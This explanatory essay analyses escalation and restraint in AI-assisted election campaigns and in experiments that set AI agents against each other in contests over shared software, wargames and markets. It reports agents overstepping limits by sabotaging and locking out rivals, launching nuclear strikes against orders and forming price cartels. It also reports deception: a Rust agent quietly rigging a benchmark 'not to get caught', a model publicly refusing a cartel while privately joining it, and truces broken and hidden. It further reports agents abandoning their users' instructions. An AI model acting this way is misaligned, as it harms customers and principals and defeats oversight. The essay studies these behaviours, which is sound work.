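| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million | Over 80% of advertisements, about 88% of spending |
| After the election | | $187 million | 90% of advertisements |

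The September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October totals come from Solender's Axios article, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). The party shares for October come from a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) and from Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026), which put Republican spending at $120 million. The final figures come from the journalism institute Poynter, as reported in Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The final total was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections.

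Between the September and October counts, Republican spending rose from roughly $66 million to $120 million. Spending by Democrats and unaligned groups rose from about $14 million to $17 million, which was only about $3 million of the $57 million total increase. These are rounded estimates, and the project may have found some older advertisements late. Even so, if these groups had retaliated in kind, their share of the spending would have grown.

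Republicans' overall spending advantage was far too small to explain their 88 percent share of AI spending. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), advertisers spent $267 million for Republican Senate candidates and $196 million for Democratic ones in the two weeks to 11 October, which gives Republicans 58 percent of the total. AI advertising was still small. The Ohio Senate race alone drew $100 million of advertising in those two weeks, not far below the total for AI advertising across all races since the cycle began.

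The counts depend on somebody noticing the AI. A fake video of a senator makes the news, but an AI-generated street scene or a script written by a chatbot usually passes without comment. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI videos had no label, so labels help little. If Democrats used AI mainly in inconspicuous ways, the counts exaggerate the difference between the parties. Such exaggeration is less likely for fake scenes of opponents, because the people shown tend to object loudly.

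### Invented scenes and real complaints

In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defaces a Bible with a crayon and says that God is non-binary. Talarico told NBC that such videos amount to lying about a candidate, and that he had tried to ban them as a state legislator.

In Georgia, Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates), used artificial scenes of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments to mock his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. The advertisements did not disclose that the scenes were artificial. Ossoff said the advertising should "come down immediately" and warned of a slippery slope towards destroying truth in political debate.

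Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, used an AI-generated version of Governor Josh Shapiro in an advertisement. The fake Shapiro says that AI made the advertisement, thanks to data centers he fast-tracked after receiving $5 million in political contributions. Shapiro's spokesman called it "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

These advertisements escalated the contest to different degrees. Attributing invented words to an opponent goes beyond ordinary criticism, as the faked recording of Alvarez did. Garrity's version is milder because it includes a statement that it is artificial. Some AI attacks hardly escalated the contest. In New York, the Republican Bruce Blakeman showed the Tooth Fairy unable to afford her work under Governor Kathy Hochul, a joke he could have made without AI by using an actor in costume.

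Solender describes AI advertisements in six races and quotes responses from Democrats or their staff in four. All four complained, but Solender doesn't report any of them answering with an AI advertisement. Solender was not counting counterattacks and could have missed some, but the lopsided spending totals are also consistent with one-sided use.

*The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) describes the choice candidates faced between responding to a fake, which gives it more attention, and ignoring it, which leaves some voters believing it. An AI-generated counterattack doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show voters that the first video was false.

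### Why didn't Democrats answer in kind?

Avoiding AI attacks was restraint if Democrats expected the attacks to win votes, but only good tactics if they expected them to backfire.

There is some evidence that they feared a backlash. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to respond badly. Republican campaigns faced the same media, but their supporters were probably more tolerant. Republicans were somewhat less sceptical of AI than Americans in general, according to polling in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Republican campaigns were also following the example of Donald Trump's White House, which had released scores of AI-generated videos, according to a Reuters review carried in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

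Democrats would also have undercut their own argument by running fakes. They presented the Republican advertisements as typical of a party that doesn't care about the truth and can't be trusted, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

In the invented race for governor, suppose an AI fake attacking Alvarez would gain Brandt 1 point after subtracting any backlash. Denouncing Alvarez's fakes would gain 2 points, but only if Brandt has made none. Brandt then does better by denouncing fakes than by making one, even with no later round in which Alvarez could retaliate. The denunciation is a form of retaliation, because it takes votes from Alvarez, but it doesn't escalate the contest. Brandt would lose this reason to avoid fakes if voters stopped caring about them, or if a test showed that a fake gained 3 points.

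A party norm against AI fits the evidence less well. Talarico had tried to ban deepfakes, and Democrats wanted to require campaigns to disclose their use of AI if they retook Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Yet pro-Democratic sponsors ran 11 percent of the AI advertisements in the September count (about 18) and spent about $11 million on them, or around $600,000 each, slightly more than the Republican average.

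Some Democratic uses of AI were flamboyant. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman running for governor of New Jersey, fights Trump in a boxing ring. No viewer would have thought the fight was real. The election was in 2025, so the video was not a response to the Republican advertisements of 2026. If Democrats had a norm against using AI, it seems to have applied more to deceptive fakes than to AI in general.

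Another possibility is that Democrats were slower to learn the technology. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were already using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for trends, while many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. This helps explain the gap in spring but is less convincing for October. AI videos are quick and inexpensive to make, as Shuham (2026) points out in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, and Democrats had months to hire someone who could make them.

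Outside groups may explain another part of the difference. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said that Republicans depended on such groups more than Democrats did. A super PAC is not itself on the ballot, and the research on attacks by independent groups suggests that they provoke less backlash than candidates' own attacks. But Paxton, Garrity and Blakeman released AI advertisements through their own campaigns, so they were evidently willing to take the blame.

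It is harder to tell whether Democrats retaliated by conventional means. They kept running attack ads, but campaigns do that in any election. Unlike the Austrian press releases, the Wesleyan counts don't show what each target did next.

Primaries would provide a cleaner test, because the rivals share a party and compete for the same voters. In a Republican runoff in Alabama, Wes Allen ran an ad in which an AI-generated raccoon, presented as the pet of his opponent, John Wahl, accused Wahl of cheating in elections. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reports that the ad failed to catch on and that many people called it creepy. One odd case can't show whether candidates copy an opponent's use of AI when both expect the same backlash, but a comparison of many primaries could.

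The midterms are therefore evidence against the idea that when one side adopts a new tactic, the other automatically adopts it too. They are much weaker evidence against retaliation in general. They also give little support to the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents escalation, since Republicans increased their use of AI month after month. Democrats were publicly condemning the practice, so a response in kind was probably not Republican strategists' main fear.

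### Did the advertisements move votes?

Talarico was one of the most frequently faked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans suffered heavy losses in races at all levels. Republican strategists concluded that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

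The losses don't prove that the advertisements failed. Republicans might have lost by more without them, or by less if the fakes put voters off. In the Texas race, Talarico won even though his side accounted for only 27 percent of advertising spending in the two weeks to 11 October. That spending covered advertising of every kind, so the effect of the AI-generated advertisements can't be isolated.

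A Utah Valley University study found that AI-generated fake media swayed opinion as effectively as real media, and that people rated the fakes as equally or more credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers in another study preferred human-made advertisements to AI-generated ones. People can dislike how an advertisement looks and still believe it, so the two findings are compatible.

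A fake that works only as well as a real recording can still help a campaign, because the opponent may never say anything damaging on camera. But ordinary advertisements in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues moved voting intentions by less than a point on average. An AI advertisement would have to be many times more persuasive for its effect to stand out in an election result.

### AI agents that talk to voters

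Staff made or commissioned these advertisements, approved them and bought the airtime, so most involved AI tools rather than AI agents. An agent that talks with voters has more freedom, because it has to decide what to say each time a voter answers.

American campaigns have experimented with AI agents since at least 2023. That December, Reuters described Ashley, an AI caller that phoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat seeking a House seat in Pennsylvania. The campaign chose whom to call and supplied the candidate's positions. Ashley composed its own replies instead of playing recorded ones, and used information about each voter to steer the conversation towards issues that mattered to that person. Daniels chose a robotic voice so that voters would know they weren't talking to a human.

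The following month, a super PAC supporting the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips launched Dean.Bot, which let website visitors talk with an imitation of him. OpenAI, whose model the bot used, suspended the developer for breaking its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without consent. Both early users were on the Democratic side, which is another reason to doubt that Democrats have a lasting aversion to the technology.

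By April 2026, Republicans were planning to have agents phone voters and try to persuade them to support the party's candidates, though a Republican operative told Axios that this was still to come. Text conversations can work the same way, with staff setting the goal and limits and the agent writing each message. Staff can read a sample of the exchanges afterwards, but if they had to approve every message, the agent would save them much less work.

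Opposing campaigns would also struggle to see what these agents say. They can watch a television advertisement and object to it the same day, but they would learn about a private conversation only if the voter shared it.

### How persuasive is a conversation with AI?

Conversations appear to persuade people much more than advertisements do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to chat with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

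The models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, some of it false. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people, in which training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that rewards its agent only for changing minds could therefore spread false claims about its opponent without anyone having asked for them.

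In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers, but they don't show whether AI can change votes. Contact from campaigns persuades almost nobody in general elections, so even tripling its effect would leave it very small.

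Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

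One likely reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. A campaign using the stronger method would therefore need voters willing to sit through an argument. If 1 percent of the electorate did so and each moved by 21 points, average opinion would shift by 0.21 points. Reaching a tenth of the electorate would shift it by 2.1 points, enough to decide a close contest. Both estimates are generous, because participants in experiments agree to take part and voters may change their minds about an economic policy more easily than about a candidate.

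### When both sides have the same tools

If Alvarez and Brandt both deploy equally persuasive agents and reach the same voters, their efforts may cancel out. But a campaign can't know beforehand whether equal tools will work as well for it as for its rival. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the model arguing for Harris moved its audience more than twice as far as the one arguing for Trump.

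Cheap tools can also make a truce harder to sustain. If AI halves the cost of mutual attack to each side in the constant-sum version of the race, from 0.5 to 0.25, the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint rises from 0.67 to 0.8, because the campaigns save less by stopping. The cost of attacking each other on television may not fall much, because AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce but doesn't lower the price of airtime. The cost of text conversations could fall much further because they need no airtime.

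Over a longer period, rivals may use persuasion to prevent the other side from undoing their work. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models political elites that need majority support for their policies and can pay to change public opinion, which AI makes cheaper. A single elite may later want a different policy, and a small majority is easier to reverse, so the elite tends to push the public towards an even split, which counts as the most polarised state.

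When two opposed elites alternate in power, the one in office also wants to leave public opinion where its successor will find it expensive to overturn. Kunievsky calls these positions semi-locks, and the public is more united at them. Cheaper persuasion can therefore increase or reduce polarisation, depending on which motive is stronger.

A simplified calculation shows how such a lock works. Suppose moving support by x points costs kx², and winning back a majority is worth 100 to the elite out of power. With k = 1, moving support by 10 points costs 100, so a policy with more than 60 percent support is safe. If AI reduces k to 0.25, the same 100 buys a shift of 20 points, and the elite in office must raise support above 70 percent to protect the policy. Once k falls below 0.04, even a policy with unanimous support is not safe.

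In this calculation, an elite starting from an even split must spend at least 100 to protect its policy, however cheap persuasion becomes. Better tools make each point of opinion cheaper to move, but the elite then has to move opinion further. Kunievsky's elites take turns, whereas Alvarez and Brandt try to persuade voters at the same time, so his result applies better to parties that expect to alternate in government for decades than to two candidates in the last weeks of a race.

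## How do AI agents behave when they are set against each other?

So far, campaigns have used agents to talk to voters, not to rivals' agents. Most of the evidence on what agents do to each other comes from experiments in which researchers had them fight over a computer system, act out wars or sell the same goods.

### A turf war over one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how agents behaved when given conflicting instructions. The company designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None of them knew about the others at the start. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic carried out 120 runs with each model.

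With every model Anthropic used, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its own instructions. Without being told to, they began to sabotage one another, and they became more aggressive as the run went on. They undid each other's work and automated the process, cut off each other's access to the system, and disguised their own software as a rival's.

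Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one agent gave up; truce, where all three agreed on a way to stop; and runs that never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours, while dozens of runs with the two older models were still unresolved after four.

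Agents reached truces when they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left apologies in the shared files, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide.

The 98 percent figure measures how conflicts ended, not how often agents held back. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which Anthropic counts as truces, one agent locked out the others before restoring their access and negotiating. If Alvarez's agent froze Brandt's advertising accounts for the last afternoon before the vote and then apologised, Brandt would still have lost an afternoon of advertising. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often succeeded in locking out their rivals before making peace, and warns that more capable agents can resort to force more quickly.

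In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute by agreeing to measure how well each version of the program performed and let the winner keep the program. In one of these runs, the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to get caught. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

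This ended the conflict, but two of the three principals got nothing they had asked for, and their agents had staked the whole task on a contest without consulting them. A principal might well accept such a deal if, for example, everyone had approved a formal contract between the agents beforehand.

The truces may also have been easier to reach than truces between real rivals. All three agents were copies of one model, so each could guess fairly well how the others would reason. They could also ask a human to settle the matter, which makes sense when three colleagues have given conflicting orders, but Alvarez and Brandt have no common boss to ask.

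Copies of the same model don't always cooperate. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could exchange messages, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. In another experiment, agents that couldn't communicate had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with programs that requested a turn 30 times a second, which made the system almost useless to all of them even though no agent had attacked another. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

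### When do agents strike first?

The turf war had no fixed payoffs, so it is hard to say whether an agent gained or lost by attacking. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler contest with a clear ranking of outcomes. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing. Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma, but the outcomes rank as in the prisoner's dilemma, so agents have a reason to attack even if they don't fear each other.

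Any attack ends the game, and a game with no attack stops after ten periods. In the basic version, the agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown. The other three versions each change one thing: one adds a third agent, one tells the agents there will be exactly ten periods, and one lets them send public messages. Four models played each version 20 times against copies of themselves, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the share of games in which an agent attacked. The figures for single models are calculated from the averages Chupilkin reports with one model left out at a time.

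| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. Every version had the same ten-period limit, and only the agents' knowledge of it changed. Sonnet went from no wars to a war in every game when it knew the limit. Many agents explicitly reasoned by backward induction, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. Embrey and colleagues found that people are slower to give up on cooperation.

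Part of this difference comes from the rules. One attack by either side ends Chupilkin's game for good, so a single attack in ten periods counts as a war. The human experiments instead measured the share of cooperative choices. Affonso used that measure for AI models too, and some of them kept cooperating even when they knew when the game would end. Knowing this clearly makes agents more likely to attack, but the figure of 100 percent is specific to Chupilkin's game.

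A third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because there is one more agent that might attack. Suppose each copy of GPT-5 Mini has a 50 percent chance of attacking in the first period, independently of the others. With two agents, the chance of war is 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent, as in the basic version. With three, it is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent, or 17 to 18 games out of 20. War actually broke out in 19 of the 20 games (95 percent), which is too close to the expected number to show that GPT-5 Mini changed its behaviour. Having one more possible attacker does not explain Sonnet's results, however. Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, so adding another equally peaceful copy should have changed nothing, yet 6 of its 20 three-agent games ended in war.

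Letting the agents message each other reduced the number of wars from 52 to 34. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would remove the advantage of surprise if both complied, but neither was bound to. Agents could read a message only from the period after it was sent, and nearly all wars began in the first period, so the messages themselves can't explain most of the reduction. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have been enough to prevent most of those wars.

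Messages also did not reduce how often one agent held back while the other attacked. This happened in 25 of the 80 basic games and 27 of the 80 games with messages, but the number of games in which both attacked at once fell from 27 to 7. Brandt's worst outcome is to hold back alone, so a channel between the two agents would not have protected Brandt in this experiment.

Of the 52 wars in the basic version, 51 began in the first period. The game has only one kind of attack, which ends everything, so an agent can't try a small provocation, give a measured reply or escalate gradually. The results show how readily agents start a war, but not whether they would have moved towards one step by step, as the agents in the two campaigns did when each replied a little more sharply than the last.

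### Step by step towards nuclear war

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment that did allow gradual escalation. Their agents led invented nations and could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The model that escalated most was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models, in which agents sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

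Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, followed agents through much longer crises. Two agents, each running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash, led opposing nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both sides chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Each side also announced, truthfully or not, what it intended to do.

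In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets. Opponents rarely backed down after nuclear threats. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of these actions, and after 18 percent of those that involved nuclear use or something more extreme. They usually escalated further. Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell from these figures whether threats made matters worse or merely failed to help.

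No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

#### Restraint that rivals exploited

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against the other two models. Its opponents came to predict that it would not escalate far, and they escalated as though they risked little. Claude made better use of its reputation. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but once it reached the lower nuclear levels, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

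The same restraint worked well against a restrained opponent. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear level. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn four, and their game ended by turn seven. A principal therefore can't judge how safe an agent is without knowing which opponent it will face, and a rival can quickly replace its agent.

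An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found a similar weakness in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's models at that time were highly cooperative and did very badly among hostile opponents because of it. Affonso's results showed that such behavior can disappear within a few versions.

#### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline, where the side with more territory at the end won. It won six of its eight games against the other models. Its highest level of escalation in a typical game rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening the enemy's cities. In one 20-turn game, it held back for 18 turns, until its opponent expected it to keep doing so, and then launched a series of nuclear strikes on turn 19.

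This looks like the end-of-game effect in Chupilkin's experiment, but the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, agents read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat meant the execution or imprisonment of the country's leaders and that all options must be considered. An agent that escalates after reading these instructions is partly following them. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the stories.

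The fairest comparison is with a race for mineral deposits, in which the winner after 15 turns took everything. The instructions for that scenario didn't recommend nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 used them in both of its games and won both. It had rarely used them in games without a deadline. Two games are very few, but they suggest that the deadline itself had some effect.

#### Accidents and the scoring

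Payne also included accidents. After any action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

These accidents could only escalate a crisis. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that 46 of them occurred in 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the game ended before it could explain or correct the mistake. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately. Payne reports this too, but elsewhere treats GPT-5.2 as having been willing to launch an all-out attack. The accidents do much less to explain why nuclear use was so common at lower levels, because they happened only after a side had already chosen a nuclear-level action.

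The accidents did create a realistic problem, since an opponent could see the harm but not whether anyone had intended it. A model could have admitted the mistake in its public statement, much as the German soldier did when he blamed the Prussian artillery. In several games, Claude instead reasoned that it could use its opponent's uncertainty as cover for its next deliberate escalation.

The scoring matters more than the accidents. The side that chose the more extreme action took territory from the other, in proportion to the difference between their actions. Threats against cities had their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Both sides lost troops and weapons when they fought, but the winner was the side with more territory. This is close to the constant-sum election, in which attacks cancel out and no amount of patience can sustain restraint. Under these rules, it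 isn't very surprising that nobody offered a concession. By contrast, an endless fight in Anthropic's turf war left all three agents without a working program, which gave them a shared reason to stop.

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that Payne's results offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. Keay's own simulations supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Nuclear weapons were used when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign, but their use usually remained limited. Stalemates and pauses were more common than victories. Having to write down the case for restraint may well make a model more restrained, so neither Payne's design nor Keay's shows how a model would behave if left to itself.

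Newer models have also replaced the three that Payne tested, as he expected. In Anthropic's experiment, models that mostly fought to the end were only a few versions apart from one that nearly always made peace, so results for older models are a poor guide to how their successors will behave. Payne's findings about the importance of the opponent, the deadline and the scoring carry over best to newer models.

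### The same crisis, asked five times

A single game doesn't show whether a model would make the same choices again. To test this, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models questions about nuclear policy, putting each question to each model five times. The 76 questions about escalation described a crisis and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models answered each question in a single turn, with no opponent.

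Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. That share ranged from 13 percent for Gemini to 42 percent for DeepSeek. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

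Changing the wording had a modest effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and a nuclear strike was a possible response. In the version that mentioned a strategic strike, these sentences raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The language of the question may matter more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

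The country the model advised made a bigger difference than the added sentences. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was about 10 percent when the model advised the United States and 31 percent when it advised North Korea in the same situations. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. For instance, about a quarter of sampled answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Even so, two principals could give the same model the same problem, and it could advise one to escalate and the other to hold back.

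Every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, which seems hard to reconcile with Payne's games. Part of the explanation is that a game offers many chances to cross the line. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would do so at least once in

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28,

or 28 percent of games. The actual shares were 64 percent for GPT-5.2, 79 percent for Gemini and 86 percent for Claude. The rest of the gap presumably comes from facing an opponent that escalates too, under rules that reward it. Testing an agent on single questions will therefore tell a principal little about what the agent will do in the fifteenth round of a quarrel.

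These results don't show that AI agents are more aggressive than people, because most of the experiments had no human players. As an exception, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

### Agents that agree not to compete

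Agents also hold back from competing in markets, not only in sabotage or war. A seller can take customers from its rivals by cutting its price. If every seller refrains from doing so, they are showing restraint in the same sense as campaigns that keep a truce.

Anthropic had three to eight AI agents sell the same product, which they all bought at the same wholesale price. It told each agent to maximise its own profit. In the textbook model of such a market, Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers undercut each other until almost no profit is left. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude. In the first round, one argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

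Anthropic then removed every direct communication channel between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone don't prove it. Sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price, because any that charged more would lose its customers. Collusion would keep the price further above cost, but Anthropic doesn't report that margin for the version without a channel. Tacit price-fixing, in which sellers keep prices high without discussing it, is therefore difficult for an outsider to establish.

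Explicit collusion is easier to see. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated eight-round auctions in which agents could chat. All the models tested used the chat to form cartels, groups of competitors that agree on prices, although nobody had suggested it.

#### Truces between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, runs longer contests in which AI models manage simulated vending machines. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

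AI agents have formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena since at least Claude Opus 4.6, which formed one with its competitors, as Futurism reported. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* compared three newer models, and Claude Fable 5 was the only one that started price collusion in the Arena. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. In one case, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match the others' prices, so a rival or regulator who read only its messages would have thought it was competing honestly.

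The deals often didn't last. In an Arena round in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol faced Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

The condition for restraint explains both why such a deal is attractive and why it is fragile. Suppose n sellers charge the same price and share the customers equally, so that each earns 1/n of the total profit. A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent takes nearly all of the profit for one day. After that, a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If the total profit is 1, then R = 1/n, T is about 1 and P = 0, and the threshold becomes

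δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) ≈ 1 − 1/n.

This threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. Sellers that can change their prices every day should easily meet it, because tomorrow's profit is worth almost as much as today's. By these figures, Sol gave up a year of shared profit for a few days of higher profit.

Sol's behavior would make more sense if it cared mainly about finishing ahead of the others. When Andon Labs tested Mythos Preview in the Arena, the instructions threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's account of that test. A threat like this makes an agent's rank matter more than its profit. Profit shared equally with competitors doesn't improve an agent's rank, so joining a cartel is useful mainly if the agent then betrays it. A prize for the best player had the same effect in early experiments by Roth and Murnighan.

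In July, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also hid one broken deal from Kimi K3 for a week. Breaking promises brought no obvious advantage. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, the Japanese site TechFeed reported. With only three models to compare, the balances may reflect business skill more than honesty.

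TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model that rarely deceives the people it works for may still deceive competitors when its only goal is profit.

Campaigns and companies will often choose different suppliers, so the 98 percent figure for truces among copies of Mythos 5 is little guide to how well a truce between their agents would hold. In the vending machine Arena, agents from different developers made deals readily but broke 14 of them in the July runs. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the broken deals to the mix of models alone.

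### Who pays when agents stop competing?

Cartels make customers pay more. Suppose competition would have brought the price of a drink down to 1.60 dollars, but the three sellers kept to their price floor of 2.15. If they sold 100 bottles a day, customers would pay them an extra 55 dollars a day. Some people who would have bought a drink at the lower price would go without. In the Arena game with Opus 4.6, the price of bottled water rose to 3 dollars, according to Futurism. Customers who complained also got little back from Opus 5, which paid only 8.54 dollars in refunds across six Arena runs.

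The agents' owners profit from a cartel, but they may also face legal penalties for it. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements. An owner who had told the agent only to maximise profit would then be part of a cartel without having decided to join one.

The agents that lost the contest over the shared program bargained away their whole task in return for peace. Their principals bore the loss, though neither had a say in whether peace was worth it. Brandt's agent could make a similar trade by agreeing to leave a group of undecided voters to Alvarez in exchange for an end to the attacks.

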